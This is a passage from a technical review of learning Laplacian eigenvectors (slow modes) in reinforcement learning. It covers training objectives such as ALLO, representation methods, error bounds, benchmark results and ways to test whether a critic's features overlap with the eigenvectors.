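The product ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f times g over the visited states, and ⟨f, Lf⟩ is one feature's contribution to G. Change in the first feature now has the largest weight, so the smoothest pattern has to go there. With weights of 2 and 1, the weighted objective is 0.293 for the corridor's correct order, 0.439 for the 45-degree rotation and 0.586 for the reversed order. Wang and colleagues prove that the eigenvectors are the only minimum, up to sign, if the K eigenvalues all differ and the features stay within the span of the top K eigenvectors. They use the weights K, K − 1, …, 1, which is the same as adding up the graph drawing objectives for the first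 feature, the first two, and so on. Two other decreasing sequences worked about as well.

They trained ten features on data from a uniformly random policy with random starting states. They scored each feature by the absolute cosine between it and the true eigenvector of the same rank, then averaged the scores over the ten features and three runs.

| Environment | Input | Graph drawing | Weighted |
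|---|---|---|---|
| GridRoom | Coordinates | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GridRoom | Image | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| GridMaze | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| GridMaze | Image | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| PointRoom (continuous) | Coordinates | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| PointMaze (continuous) | Coordinates | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The unweighted network may have found nearly the right span with arbitrary axes, despite its poor result in the middle column, because a random rotation of the ten correct eigenvectors would score only 0.26 on average. Wu and colleagues made their own network's features orthonormal before computing G, so rotation didn't affect the score. On a four-room grid, their method approximated the eigenvectors better than two earlier methods, especially when the inputs were coordinates or images.

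Rotating the features does not change their subspace overlap with a critic, and an analyst can still remove the constant from rotated features because it is known in advance. But identifying which slow modes a critic contains, or labelling a single unit as a left-right detector, requires the individual eigenvectors.

### Recovering the eigenvalues as well

The weighted method is also hard to tune. In *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) found that the best penalty weight varied between environments, and that earlier work had chosen it by comparing the result with the true eigenvectors. That comparison is impossible in an environment whose eigenvectors are unknown.

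Their remedy is the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO). The network minimises the following expression over the features, while a set of multipliers mⱼₖ changes so as to maximise it:

Σᵢ ⟨fᵢ, Lfᵢ⟩ + Σ mⱼₖ(⟨fⱼ, SG[fₖ]⟩ − δⱼₖ) + b Σ (⟨fⱼ, SG[fₖ]⟩ − δⱼₖ)²

The last two sums run over pairs with k ≤ j, and SG is the stop-gradient.

- **The first sum** is the graph drawing objective.
- **The second sum** removes the shrinkage. Each multiplier keeps growing or falling for as long as its condition does not hold, so training can only come to rest when every condition holds exactly, even though b is finite.
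- **The third sum** is the earlier penalty, which helps to stabilise training.
- **The stop-gradients** set the order. Feature 2 has to stay perpendicular to feature 1, but feature 1 never adjusts to feature 2. The first feature therefore finds the smoothest pattern as if it were alone, the second finds the smoothest pattern perpendicular to the first, and so on.

At equilibrium, each feature satisfies 2Lfᵢ + mᵢᵢfᵢ = 0, so it is an eigenvector of L, and its multiplier mᵢᵢ is −2ℓ, where ℓ is its eigenvalue. In the corridor, m₂₂ settles at −0.586, so ℓ = 0.293 and the corresponding eigenvalue of P is 1 − ℓ = 0.707.

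Any K eigenvectors in any order are an equilibrium of training, but Gomez and colleagues prove that only the K smoothest, in the right order, are stable if the eigenvalues differ and b is large enough. Any b above 2 is large enough, so choosing b no longer requires knowing the solution in advance. They tested this by shuffling the network's outputs every 20,000 training steps in 12 grid environments, and the outputs returned to the right order each time.

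The eigenvalues let us convert distances on the map into numbers of steps. If we divide each non-constant eigenvector by the square root of its ℓ, the squared distance between two states equals the average number of steps in a round trip between them. For the corridor's two ends this is 24 steps, of which the slow mode contributes 23.3. Rotated features can't be rescaled this way because they mix eigenvectors with different eigenvalues.

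### How accurate are the learned eigenvectors?

Gomez and colleagues compared ALLO with the weighted objective on the 12 grids, using 11 features, a million transitions and 60 runs per grid. They fixed the settings beforehand on three environments. With coordinates as input, ALLO's average cosine with the true eigenvectors was above 0.99 in 11 grids. Some of the results:

| Grid | Weighted | ALLO |
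|---|---|---|
| GridMaze-7 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| GridRoom-4 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GridMaze-32 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| GridRoom-64 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| GridRoomSym-4 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Gomez and colleagues attribute the weighted method's errors to rotations, which they say remain resting points once a penalty replaces the exact condition. Their proof shows only that features at rest must violate the condition, and shrunken eigenvectors violate it too. For two features, setting both gradients to zero gives two expressions for ⟨f₁, Lf₂⟩, which agree only if the features are perpendicular or the second one is zero. Every resting point then consists of eigenvectors that have only shrunk.

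Shrinkage appears to have caused the worst failure. In GridMaze-7, the weighted method's eigenvalue estimates drop to zero from the fourth feature on. Keeping only three of 11 features would give a similarity of about 0.27, close to the observed 0.30. In GridRoom-4, only the last estimate is zero, and keeping ten of 11 features would give 0.91, which matches the observed similarity. The GridRoom-4 estimates also decline almost linearly relative to ALLO's, as the shrinkage formula predicts. However, the cut-off is lower than the nominal penalty weight of 2 would imply, so this explanation assumes that the code scales the two terms differently.

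Rotation is the more likely problem in the large grids. Two of GridRoom-64's eigenvalues ℓ are about 0.0020 and 0.0021, so mixing their eigenvectors hardly changes the objective, and the gradient that would separate them is weak. Plots of the weighted method's features there show irregular mixtures with extra peaks.

GridRoomSym-4 has pairs of equal eigenvalues, and any rotation of the two eigenvectors within such a pair is equally correct. This may help explain why both methods scored low there, but it cannot fully explain it, because GridRoom-1 also has equal pairs and both methods scored 0.99 on it.

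ALLO was less reliable with images as input. It found the true eigenvectors in only six of 12 grids, and its average in GridMaze-32 was 0.62. Some runs succeeded, while in others the network's output collapsed to a constant. Gomez and colleagues suspect the training settings, which they had reused from the runs with coordinates.

ALLO's eigenvalue estimates were better than the weighted method's but biased. For the slowest non-constant mode in GridMaze-7, ALLO estimated ℓ = 0.133, while the true value was 0.183. The spread between runs was below 0.001, so averaging more runs would not remove the bias. In a separate GridMaze-19 test, removing the multipliers did not reduce eigenvector accuracy, while the stop-gradients and a gradually increasing penalty weight both improved it. An analyst who needs only the eigenvectors could therefore omit the multipliers.

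Ryu, Zhou and Wornell (2025), in *Revisiting Orbital Minimization Method for Neural Operator Decomposition*, adapt an objective from computational chemistry that needs no separate penalty:

−trace((2I − ΦᵀΦ)ΦᵀAΦ)

If A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, the objective is minimized by perpendicular features of length 1 that span the top eigenvectors of A, without shrinkage. A nested version puts the eigenvectors in order. The method fails if A has a negative eigenvalue. With A = P in the corridor, the constant eigenvector at length 1 gives an objective of −1, but the most jagged eigenvector gives −5.66 at length 2 and still lower values at larger lengths. Using I + P instead fixes this because it raises every eigenvalue by 1, so none is negative, and keeps their order.

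### Factoring other matrices

Singular vectors don't require a symmetric matrix. *Representations and Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Singular Value Decomposition* (Chandak, Thakoor and colleagues, 2023) uses one-step transitions because they are easier to estimate than the SR. It factors the matrix ΞP, where Ξ holds each state's share of the data.

One method trains two networks, f for the current state and g for the next one, and averages the products fⱼ(s)gₖ(s′) over transitions to form a K-by-K table. Training makes the diagonal entries large and pushes the others towards zero. Batch normalisation, which rescales each output to a standard size over a batch of data, stops the diagonal entries from growing without limit. As with the graph drawing penalty, an unbiased estimate of the squared averages needs two independent batches.

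Since the matrix contains Ξ, its singular vectors depend on how often the agent has visited each state. If the corridor's data contain state 4 nine times as often as each other state, the leading left singular vector of ΞP is (0.00, 0.06, 0.06, 1.00), which mainly detects state 4. If the data contained every state equally often, the vector would be constant. Chandak and colleagues use this dependence, because the length of a state's feature vector, suitably weighted, shows how rarely the agent has visited it. But the dependence makes the vectors less useful to an analyst who wants a map of the environment. The network version may be less affected, since batch normalisation also weights states by how often they occur.

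Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, remove the policy from the matrix. They factor the probability of each next state given a state and an action:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′)

This table does not include the agent's policy, so if the features φ can also express the reward, they can express the action values of every policy exactly. Gao and colleagues organise several ways of learning such features from data, including contrastive methods, which train a network to tell real transitions from random pairs of states.

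These features need not favour slow modes. In the corridor, the table has eight rows, one for each pair of state and action, and exactly two of them lead to each state. All four singular values are therefore √2, so the smoothest pattern has the same singular value as the most jagged. Averaging over a random policy gave them different eigenvalues in P. The corridor's reward would need a fifth feature, because it depends on the state the agent leaves, while the other four features depend only on the state it enters.

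Gao and colleagues compare several representations by their underlying matrices. The table below extends their comparison. Its last column assumes a fixed policy.

| Method | What it factors | Depends on the policy? | Depends on the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues | Eigenvectors of I − ½(P + D⁻¹PᵀD) | Yes | No |
| Successor features | Left singular vectors of (I − γP)⁻¹ | Yes | No |
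| Chandak and colleagues | Singular vectors of ΞP | Yes, and on the data | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Singular vectors of P(s′ given s, a) | No | No, but values also require the reward to fit the features |
| *DROGO* | Top eigenvector of the default representation | Yes, on a default policy | Yes |
| Krylov basis | r, Pr, P²r, … (no factoring) | Yes | Yes |

*DROGO* adapts the graph drawing objective, with another matrix in place of the Laplacian, and its network learns the eigenvector's logarithm.

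Only the first three rows of the table are candidates for a reward-free map under a given policy. The last two can serve as controls. If a critic matches them better than it matches the Laplacian, it has probably learned something about its reward.

### How connectivity affects the error

Giorgi and colleagues bound the error of a value function built from K learned Laplacian features. They measure values without discounting, as the total amount by which future rewards exceed their long-run average. With v for these values, r̄ for the reward minus its average, and sizes weighted by visit frequency, the bound is

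error ≤ |r̄| / √(ℓ₂ℓ_{K+1}) + |v| × √(2ε / (ℓ_{K+1} − ℓ_K)).

The first term accounts for the eigenvectors that the features leave out. It grows as ℓ₂ falls, so bottlenecks make it larger. The second term accounts for imperfect training, where ε is the difference between the learned features' value of G and the lowest possible value. The bound assumes orthonormal features, the best possible head weights and a chain in which every state can reach every other.

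In the corridor with a reward in state 4 and K = 2, exact eigenvectors make ε zero, which leaves the first term:

| | Open corridor | Narrow door |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | 0.293 | 0.0475 |
| Bound | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| Actual error | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Size of v | 1.15 | 5.53 |
| Error relative to v | 23% | 6% |

The narrow door slightly increases the absolute error but greatly reduces the relative error, because nearly all of v is now the slow mode. Slow modes can therefore still describe the *shape* of a value function well when there is a bottleneck. Reversible chains also have a tighter bound that doesn't involve ℓ₂. The amount of each mode in v is its amount in r̄ divided by that mode's ℓ, so the error is at most |r̄|/ℓ_{K+1}, or 0.43 in both corridors. This argument fails for irreversible chains, but the bound with ℓ₂ still holds for them.

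In simulations on 15-by-15 grids, Giorgi and colleagues placed up to 50 walls and approximated the values with 20 features. The error rose as connectivity fell, for both exact and learned eigenvectors. The reported errors are absolute, and walls can make the values larger, so these results don't show that the features fitted the shape of the value function less well.

Because of the second term, small training errors in the reference do less harm to the comparison with a critic if the analyst chooses K at a large gap. In GridRoom-64, cutting after the fifth eigenvector leaves a gap of about 0.0001. A training error ε of the same size then gives a factor of 1.4. Distances between subspaces on this measure never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Cutting after the sixth eigenvector widens the gap to about 0.0014, which lowers the factor to 0.38 for the same ε.

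### Where the reference directions go wrong

These objectives average over the agent's data, so they train the network poorly on states the agent rarely visits. For the corridor agent that steps right with probability 0.9, only one transition in 820 starts in state 1. A slow mode with an average square of 1 must reach about 17.9 in that state, which then contributes 39% of the average. A random batch of 256 transitions would miss state 1 nearly three times out of four, so a large part of the slow mode's training signal is missing from most batches and overweighted in the rest. In states that never occur in the data, the network's output is an extrapolation that may be wrong even if it looks smooth. Wang and colleagues and Gomez and colleagues avoided the problem by starting the agent in random states, which is impossible in many real tasks.

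**Disconnected regions.** If the corridor's middle door closes completely, the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) never changes along any transition, so it has ℓ = 0, like the constant pattern. With n separate regions, n perpendicular patterns have ℓ = 0, and each is constant within every region. The first n features then distinguish the regions but not positions within them. Their eigenvalues are equal, so neither the weighted objective nor ALLO can determine their order. The bound of Giorgi and colleagues doesn't apply, because ℓ₂ is zero.

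Suppose the narrow door lets the agent pass only to the right, and the data include all four states equally often. The graph drawing objective is then the same as for a two-way door that opens half as often. The learned features still separate the rooms, but an analyst could not tell from them that the agent can never return. Data from an uninterrupted run would eventually come only from the right room.

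The reference directions change with the policy, and Haluška, Solinas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* that ALLO has to start again for each new graph. They instead train one model for a family of graphs with the same nodes. The model takes a sample of links from an unfamiliar graph and outputs Laplacian features for it. They scored these features by how well distances between nodes separate linked pairs from unlinked ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As the graphs grew from 10 to 20 nodes, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.95 on random trees and from 0.98 to 0.85 on graphs with a few highly connected hubs. An agent's policies during training form a similar family, with the same states but changing transition probabilities. Even a small maze has more than 20 states, though, so for now an analyst who wants to follow a critic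 through training has to learn new reference directions at each checkpoint.

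## Does it help agents to be trained towards spectral features?

Slow modes can be useful to an agent as well as to an analyst. An improvement in play after designers add them doesn't establish that the agent's critic lacked them, nor does a lack of improvement establish that the critic already had them.

The corridor's one-feature critic is a counterexample to the second. Its predictions are already perfect, so adding the slow mode cannot improve them, yet the slow mode was never one of its features.

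When an extra training task improves an agent, the reason is equally unclear. The task may strengthen a slow mode that the critic already contains, but so faintly that a head needs enormous weights to read it. It may also keep the features from collapsing, come with a better-tuned optimiser, or lead the agent to states it would not otherwise have reached. Interpreting a gain therefore requires knowing where in the agent the slow modes are and what the comparison agent lacked.

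### Random predictions on top of a critic

The most direct test adds prediction heads to a critic that also learns from reward. Lyle and Rowland added random cumulants to Double DQN and tested it on five Atari games and a harder version of Pong, in which the agent never saw the penalty for losing a point. Two of the comparison agents also had many heads, but every head predicted the ordinary game score, so these agents controlled for the effect of having extra heads.

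Random cumulants did well where rewards were sparse, above all in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to make dozens of correct moves before its first reward. Lyle and Rowland expected them to hurt performance in games with frequent rewards, but the cumulants helped there too, although learning was unstable in Seaquest. They also removed the common small rewards, such as the points for pellets in Ms. Pac-Man, from three other games, and no agent learned to play those versions reasonably well.

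It would be natural to credit slow modes for the gains, but the cumulants in this experiment don't favour them. Each one was the *change* in the output f of a random, untrained network from one state to the next, times a constant. For a fixed policy, the expected cumulant is proportional to (P − I)f, and its value function is proportional to

(I − γP)⁻¹(P − I)f.

If f contains an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the value function contains that eigenvector multiplied by −(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). The table shows the size of this factor in the corridor at γ = 0.9, next to the factor for a cumulant equal to f.

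| Eigenvalue of P | Cumulant is f | Cumulant is the change in f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.707 (slow mode) | 2.75 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.707 | 0.61 | 1.04 |

The SR's preference for slow patterns is gone. With the narrow door, where the slow mode matters most, the slow mode's factor rises to 7.0 in the middle column but falls to 0.33 in the last. The heads in effect learned to reproduce the random network's output with the slowest patterns weakened. A random network gives similar outputs for similar images, so its output may already be fairly smooth, but bootstrapping did not make it smoother. The gains in sparse games fit the simpler explanation that nonzero targets preserve the features.

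Two more details count against the many-cumulant theory as the explanation. Farebrother and colleagues point out that a single auxiliary task gave the best results in these tests, but the theorems assume many tasks. The random-cumulant agent also used a different optimiser from plain Double DQN, with a learning rate tuned for it.

A later experiment, reported alongside the proof that fast heads perform a version of PCA, tuned the baseline as well. It used 15 Atari games that DQN already plays reasonably well, with three runs each. Lowering DQN's learning rate from 0.00025 to 0.0001 gave the best baseline, and adding 16 random value predictions to it brought only a marginal gain. These heads used the random networks' outputs directly as rewards, so their targets did favour slow modes. The experiment closer to the theory therefore had the smaller gain, though DQN also had less room to improve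 on these games.

### Can slow features replace the reward-trained ones?

Farebrother and colleagues removed the reward from feature learning altogether. Their proto-value networks (PVNs) learn from stored Atari transitions in two phases:

1. A large network learns to predict values for 100 random cumulants. Each cumulant is 1 in the states where a random network's output exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere. The values are those of an agent that picks actions at random, whoever collected the data.
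2. The features are frozen. A linear head then learns to play from the real reward in 3.75 million steps, compared with the usual 50 million.

On 46 games, PVN features gave higher scores than features from an untrained network, the older kind of random cumulant, self-prediction, or imitation of the stored actions. In many games, the linear agent was comparable to a fully trained DQN. So features that never depended on the game's reward can support decent play. This is evidence about which features a critic could use, but none of the four alternatives came from a critic trained on reward.

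The ablations suggest that the quality of the features comes from the heads sharing one P. Replacing the random policy's average over next actions with a maximum lowered the median score considerably. With the maximum, each head learns values for a policy that maximizes its own cumulant, so P differs between heads.

In another variant, a hash function assigned 0 or 1 to each distinct image, regardless of its appearance. This is close to the cumulant that the theorems assume, whose values in different states are unrelated. The variant did poorly, though better than an untrained network. Atari images rarely repeat, so a hundred hashes give a network almost nothing it can generalise from. A random convolutional network, by contrast, groups similar images together. Part of the apparent map in PVN features may therefore come from visual similarity, which an untrained network already captures,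 rather than from the transitions.

Larger networks benefited from more tasks. In a sweep over five games, the smallest networks did best with ten tasks or fewer, and the largest, which were eight times as wide, did best with 50 to 100. Adding more tasks than that made the features worse. The theory has no such limit, because it lets the features of each state change freely. In a real network, an extra prediction competes for capacity, so an auxiliary task's failure to help doesn't show that the critic already had the features the task would have added.

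### Slow modes as directions to explore

The largest recent gains on Atari's hardest games leave the critic's features alone. Wayfarer, the agent that Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, describe, uses slow modes to decide where to go. It consists of three networks that train at the same time on one stream of experience:

- A representation network learns Laplacian eigenvectors with ALLO.
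- A skill network learns two skills for each non-constant eigenvector. One earns an internal reward for raising the eigenvector's value, the other for lowering it.
- The main network learns from the game's reward and chooses among the joystick actions and the skills. A chosen skill, or *option*, controls the game until it ends at a random moment.

An option built on the slowest mode of a set of rooms takes the agent toward the far side of the bottleneck, which random steps would rarely reach. In Private Eye, after 6% of training, a single option could take the agent to a gun, a key item in the game. Getting there one action at a time takes about 600 correct decisions. Options learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also worked in rooms the agent had never seen, where it used them to climb down ladders and avoid skulls.

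Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten games on which agents have long made little progress, with five runs of 200 million frames each. Its median score was 0.69, where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. It beat Rainbow and IQN, two strong agents without options, and matched DreamerV3, which also learns a model of the game and plays several copies at once. No agent scored above zero in Pitfall!.

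At 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score was 2.51 times that of a version without options, but its mean score was only 1.21 times as high. A median over ten games depends mostly on the middle two, and each game had three runs, so it is clearer that options helped than how much they helped.

These results don't show what the main network's features contain, because that network has its own encoder and the eigenvectors affect it only through the options and the experience those options generate. A version that used options only for exploration stayed competitive in the games that are hardest to explore, but did worse overall. Lintunen and Machado also found that the agent favoured options just after it discovered a room and joystick actions once the room was familiar.

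The slowest pattern in a video game may be a countdown timer or passing traffic, which the agent cannot influence. Wayfarer therefore trains the encoder of its representation network to predict which action the agent took between two images, which favours information about what the agent controls. Removing this task lowered the scores. The same problem matters to anyone looking for a map in a game-playing critic, because a slow mode there could represent a timer, and a timer may well be relevant to the reward.

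### Slow modes as distances for planning

A planner needs a measure of how far apart two states are. Suitably scaled Laplacian features provide one, based on the number of steps it takes to go from one state to the other and back. ALPS, the planner in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, learns these features from stored data and groups the states into clusters. To reach a goal, it finds the shortest route from cluster to cluster, then searches for actions that bring it closer to the next cluster's centre.

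Comparing ALPS with PcLast, an earlier planner of similar design that learns its distances by a contrastive method, isolates the effect of the representation. In three small mazes, without clusters to guide the search, ALPS reached the goal in 91% to 94% of attempts and PcLast in 30% to 51%. With 16 clusters, ALPS succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts and PcLast in 57% to 62%.

The next table gives success rates on larger robotics tasks from the benchmark OGBench. The baselines are six methods that learn without a model of the environment, most of which train a value function that takes the goal as an input. "Short routes" means the data contained no complete trip across the maze.

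| Task | Best rival | ALPS |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant maze, short routes | 50% | 98% |
| Ant robot, giant maze, short routes | 2% | 92% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze, short routes | 3% | 62% |
| Ant robot, large maze, very noisy data | 10% | 90% |
| Point mass, maze with teleporters, short routes | 44% | 13% |
| Moving one cube | 68% | 68% |
| Moving two cubes | 40% | 2% |
| Button, cube and drawer | 51% | 26% |

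The gains in giant mazes suggest that value functions trained on short trips don't combine them into a reliable long-range map. But ALPS also searches explicitly for a route, which the methods it was compared with don't. Without the route between clusters, its success with the ant robot in the large maze with short routes fell from 95% to 11%. So good distances alone are not enough for long trips.

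ALPS fails with teleporters and with several cubes. A teleporter may drop the agent in a region it cannot leave, but the symmetrised Laplacian treats entrances and exits as neighbours, so ALPS sends the agent in. With several cubes, the representation gives each arrangement of them a separate location. Two states in which the arm moves one cube identically can therefore be far apart just because another cube is in a different place. A value function for moving one cube could ignore the other, so a reward-specific feature would work better here.

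### When the reward changes

Topology features should help most when the agent has to keep using them after the reward changes. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) tests this in an 84-cell grid where the goal alternates between two places every 250,000 steps. The agent fits the immediate reward as a weighted sum of 128 eigenvectors and multiplies each weight by the eigenvector's SR eigenvalue, as in the corridor. This gives each action's value under a random walk, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. When the goal moves, the agent only needs to change the weights.

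In five runs, this agent stayed close to the maximum return through every change of goal. DQN and SimpleSF, which learns its features and their discounted sums with a network, lost most of their return at each change. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues caution that the comparison was unequal. One version of their agent started with a complete map, and the other could see which cell it was in, while DQN and SimpleSF saw only images.

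DQN's features may still have contained a map. DQN had to relearn its head as well as its features, its stored experience was emptied at each change, and by then it took random actions only 10% of the time. Any of these could have caused the drop. Freezing DQN's features and refitting only the head to the new goal would have tested the features separately.

Acting on a random walk's values can also make an agent too cautious. If the only way to a piece of cheese is a narrow corridor with lava on both sides, a random walker will probably burn, so its values are negative near the corridor and an agent that acts on them stays away. A critic trained on the agent's own policy as it improves can learn that walking straight through is safe. This is one reason useful features may differ from the eigenvectors of a random walk.

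*Zero-shot* reinforcement learning makes the same demand more strictly. The agent trains without any reward, then receives one and has to act well immediately. The most successful approach learns a forward-backward (FB) representation. One network, F, describes where a state-action pair leads, and another, B, describes a pair as a destination. Training makes their dot product match an entry of the SR:

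F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) ≈ discounted visits to (s′, a′) after starting from (s, a)

The vector z specifies a policy. To compute z for a new reward, the agent multiplies B for each state-action pair by that pair's reward and sums the results. The action values are then F(s, a, z) · z. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier compared many kinds of features in 2023. According to a summary by Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, Laplacian eigenvectors were a reliable choice and came second overall, behind FB. The Laplacian features come from one fixed policy, while FB learns features for many goal-seeking policies at once.

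*Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) found that going from 25 to 400 features in a continuous four-room maze increased the TD error without improving the returns. In principle, more features should help, because the best possible approximation of the SR with d features keeps its top d singular directions. The paper's explanation is that the extra features are trained to fit fast patterns, which are hard to predict, and bootstrapping spreads the errors.

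Making the agent repeat each action several times did help. Repetition weakens the fast patterns much more than the slow ones. If ten repeats simply raised every eigenvalue to the tenth power, an eigenvalue of 0.99 would fall to 0.90 and one of 0.7 to 0.03. Five to ten repeats worked best. Raising the discount factor also emphasises slow patterns, but it made training less stable. For similar planning horizons, a lower discount factor with more repeats did better than a high discount factor alone.

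The corridor shows that actions can be repeated too many times. If an agent picks a direction at random and takes two steps that way, the slow mode's eigenvalue drops from 0.707 to 0.5. With three steps, every choice carries the agent to one end or the other, so all four states have the same future and the slow mode is gone. Azad and colleagues also saw performance fall when actions were repeated more than the best number of times, and they expect the method to work less well on tasks that need very fast reactions. Some of its benefit may also come from exploration, since an agent that repeats its actions covers more ground while it collects data.

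### Which tasks gain, and what that implies for a single-reward critic

Topology features help most when the reward is far away, rarely seen, or unknown during training, and when the hard part is getting from one region to another. They help least when frequent rewards already guide the agent and don't change. They can do harm when transitions can't be undone, or when the state contains many objects that don't matter to the current goal. These are also the cases where the features shaped by P differ most from those shaped by the reward.

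It is harder to infer an ordinary critic's features from these gains. Wayfarer and ALPS use slow modes to guide exploration or planning, and either would help even a critic with a perfect internal map. PVNs, spectral successor features and FB representations replace reward-trained features, so their results don't measure those features. Only the auxiliary heads on Atari share features with a reward-trained critic. Their clearest gains came from cumulants that don't favour slow modes, while those that do added little to a tuned agent.

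That small gain is equally consistent with a critic that already has a map of the environment and with one that has no map and doesn't need one because its reward is fixed. The theory for single-reward critics predicts the second case, and the scores don't contradict it. The performance results therefore give no good reason to expect such a critic to contain more topology than V itself would supply.

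Swapping the reward after training would be more informative. An experimenter could freeze a reward-trained critic, fit new linear heads to the values of unrelated rewards under the same policy, and compare the errors with those from PVN features and from an untrained copy of the critic. If the trained critic matched the PVN features and clearly beat the untrained copy, its features must contain much more than its own value function.

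## Do the features of trained deep critics line up with the eigenvectors?

An agent's score is poor evidence of what its critic represents. In a small environment, we can instead list the critic's features for every state, compute the slow modes, and measure how much the two have in common. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for an ordinary critic trained on a single reward, in either a DQN or an actor-critic agent. Researchers have measured several related things, which we can judge against this direct comparison.

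### Measuring the overlap

The reference directions are the top K eigenvectors of the transition matrix P. To estimate P, an analyst freezes the agent's policy, records transitions, and sets each entry to the share of steps from state s that led to s′. The analyst then chooses K at a gap between eigenvalues, keeping conjugate pairs together.

This step is awkward for DQN because its targets assume the best next action, so P describes the greedy policy, not the partly random policy that collects the data. In a deterministic maze where the episode ends at the goal, a well-trained greedy policy never enters the same state twice, so all the eigenvalues of P are 0 and there are no slow modes. The SR still has singular vectors, and the exploring policy still has slow modes, but comparing the features with either set of vectors tests a looser prediction than the theorems' own.

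Next, we run the critic on all S states and collect its features in Φ. We then subtract from each feature its average over the states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. This removes the constant pattern but doesn't change the slow modes, because every eigenvector of P with an eigenvalue other than 1 already has a visit-weighted average of zero. If the agent visits some states more than others, we should also multiply each state's row, in both the features and the reference modes, by the square root of that state's share of visits.

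Let the columns of A be an orthonormal basis for the features, and the columns of B one for the reference modes. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first angle is the smallest one between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. If both subspaces have k dimensions, then

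overlap = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / k.

Le Lan and colleagues report 1 minus this number as a distance, while Lyle and Rowland's Grassmann distance is the square root of the sum of the squared angles. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, both average the cosines without squaring them.

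The chance level depends on the similarity formula. A random direction among S states has, on average, 1/S of its squared length along each of S perpendicular axes, so a fraction k/S of that squared length lies inside any k-dimensional subspace. Ten reference directions among the 105 states of the four-room grid therefore give a chance overlap of about 0.095. Removing the constant leaves nine directions among 104, which lowers the chance overlap to 0.087. But the average *unsquared* cosine for two random ten-dimensional subspaces of the same grid is about 0.26. A reported similarity of 0.3 could therefore be close to chance or far above it, depending on whether the cosines were squared. *Arithmetic in the Wild* estimates its chance level from 1,000 simulated pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, which also shows how much the score varies between pairs.

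The measure is useless for a wide critic unless it is adjusted. With 512 features in a grid of 105 states, the features can span every possible pattern over the states, and they then contain the slow modes whatever the critic has learned. The analyst can keep only as many of the features' leading principal components as there are reference modes, or can instead measure the share of the features' total variance that lies along the slow modes. Both methods keep directions with very little variance from counting in full. The analyst should also report how much of the features' squared norm was removed with the constant component, because a critic whose features have nearly collapsed to a constant could still get a perfect score on what is left.

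### What else could produce a high overlap?

Beating chance is easy in a large environment. Ten directions among 10,000 sampled states have a chance overlap of 0.001, and almost any smooth pattern exceeds that. Even in the corridor, some patterns with no map behind them score very well. The table gives the squared overlap with the slow mode after removing the constant:

| Pattern | Open corridor | Narrow door |
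|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, on average | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The state's number (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.995 | 0.84 |
| Value function, reward in state 4 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Value function, reward at both ends | 0 | 0 |

If the critic's input includes the agent's coordinates, a single untrained unit that copies one of them can match a slow mode almost perfectly. The narrow door weakens this match because the state's number, which the unit copies, rises evenly along the corridor, while the slow mode drops at the door. Environments with walls and bottlenecks are therefore better tests than open ones. An experimenter can also give the critic an arbitrary code for each state that contains no geometric information, so that an untrained copy overlaps with the slow mode only by chance.

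The value function also inflates the score in a larger grid. In the four-room grid, a critic that has learned only its value function V might have nine feature directions, of which one is V and the other eight are random. If V lies entirely within the nine slow modes, the expected overlap between the features and those modes is 0.18, twice the chance level.

Four controls deal with these possibilities:

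| Control | If its overlap is just as high | If its overlap is much lower |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the network | Inputs and architecture may supply the slow modes | Training added slow modes |
| Same network trained on Monte Carlo returns | Bootstrapping is not needed | Bootstrapping contributed |
| Same network trained on another reward, under the same policy | The slow modes don't depend on this reward, unless both value functions contain them | The slow modes came with the reward |
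| Value function alone | The critic may contain no more of the map than V does | The features contain more slow modes than V supplies |

Complete returns are noisier than one-step targets, so the Monte Carlo control should be compared with the TD critic at equal value error rather than equal training time. An equally high overlap in the Monte Carlo critic wouldn't rule out a map, because Monte Carlo learning also finds the slow modes when it has enough cumulants.

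As a last control, the analyst can also remove V from both the features and the reference modes, as with the constant, and measure the overlap again. In the corridor with one reward in state 4, this leaves almost nothing to test, because V covers 92% of the only slow mode. A grid with several slow modes leaves more to test. If the remaining overlap is clearly higher than in the untrained copy, the critic has learned more of the environment's layout than its final predictions require.

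### Where researchers have measured overlap

Published overlap measurements come from two other settings. In one, researchers simulate the update equations with a free table of features. Lyle and Rowland did this in a four-room grid, and Le Lan and colleagues did it in the same grid and on random matrices. Both groups also trained deep agents, but evaluated them by their returns. Le Lan and colleagues, for example, pretrained DQN's features in a four-room grid and on MountainCar by having the network predict values for four kinds of cumulant. Pretraining sped up later learning, and the two kinds that reflected the transitions worked best. This indicates which features help DQN, but doesn't show which ones it would have learned without pretraining.

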